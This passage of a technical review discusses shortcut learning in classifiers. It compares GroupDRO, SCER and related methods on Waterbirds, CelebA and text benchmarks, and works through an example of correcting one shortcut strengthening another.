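The distance from the oracle, GroupDRO, also depends on which reported figure one uses. Both papers quote GroupDRO's results instead of rerunning it, and Park and colleagues list it at 78.6% on Waterbirds, 12 points below the figure that Garg and colleagues use. Garg and colleagues also list EIIL at 87.3% on Waterbirds and attribute the figure to Creager and colleagues, who reported 78.7%.

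### When correcting one shortcut strengthens another

All these scores count errors only for groups that someone has defined. If there is a second shortcut, the scores can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose shape agrees with a binary label 75% of the time, colour 85% and a corner patch 80%, each independently of the others given the label. The best classifier adds up the log-odds, which are 1.10 for shape, 1.73 for colour and 1.39 for the patch. If we reweight the images so that colour no longer predicts the label, the classifier stops using colour. Whenever patch and shape conflict, it then predicts the label the patch indicates, because the patch has the larger log-odds.

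| Images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour is misleading | 60% | 80% |
| Patch is misleading | 64% | 0% |

Someone who knew only about colour would see worst-group accuracy rise by 20 points. Before the correction, colour and shape together could outweigh a misleading patch, but afterwards shape alone cannot.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this effect in trained networks. In their UrbanCars dataset, both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues often increased reliance on the other. They also found that a watermark, a shortcut nobody had planted, affected nearly every modern vision model they tested, including models trained on ImageNet photographs.

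Delzer and Bender also found unplanned shortcuts. Some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in their small sample the bar appeared only with healthy tissue. SpRAy clustered these images by the bar instead of the colour tint. In the hair-colour data, SpRAy often grouped portraits by background colour instead of sex. Delzer and Bender studied one shortcut at a time and had no labels for the unplanned ones, so they couldn't measure whether any correction had made a network rely more on those shortcuts.

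### Smaller gains on natural correlations

The experiments by Park and colleagues allow a comparison between planted and natural correlations, although several of the ERM and GroupDRO figures come from an earlier benchmark. GroupDRO and SCER both had true group labels.

| Dataset | Correlation | ERM | GroupDRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour right 80% of the time | Planted | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
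| Waterbirds | Planted | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | Natural | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | Natural | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | Natural | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

SCER improves on ERM by 43 and 22 points on the planted shortcuts, but by only about ten on each of the two text datasets. A method that has to infer its groups would usually have less to gain on the text datasets. CelebA shows that a natural correlation can do as much damage as a planted one. But researchers chose to study hair colour and sex in those portraits because the two are strongly related, so the result is not evidence of how often an arbitrary collection of photographs contains such a strong shortcut.

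The land-cover test, a natural shift between places, gives a similarly modest picture, since ZIN barely outperformed EIIL there.

The natural datasets also come with predefined groups, such as the identities mentioned in a comment or the size of a follicle. To test a model on unknown shortcuts, researchers need data from a source they haven't used for training or tuning. Delzer and Bender used images from two of the five hospitals in the breast cancer dataset. Images from the other three would show whether a corrected network stays accurate despite differences that nobody has labelled.
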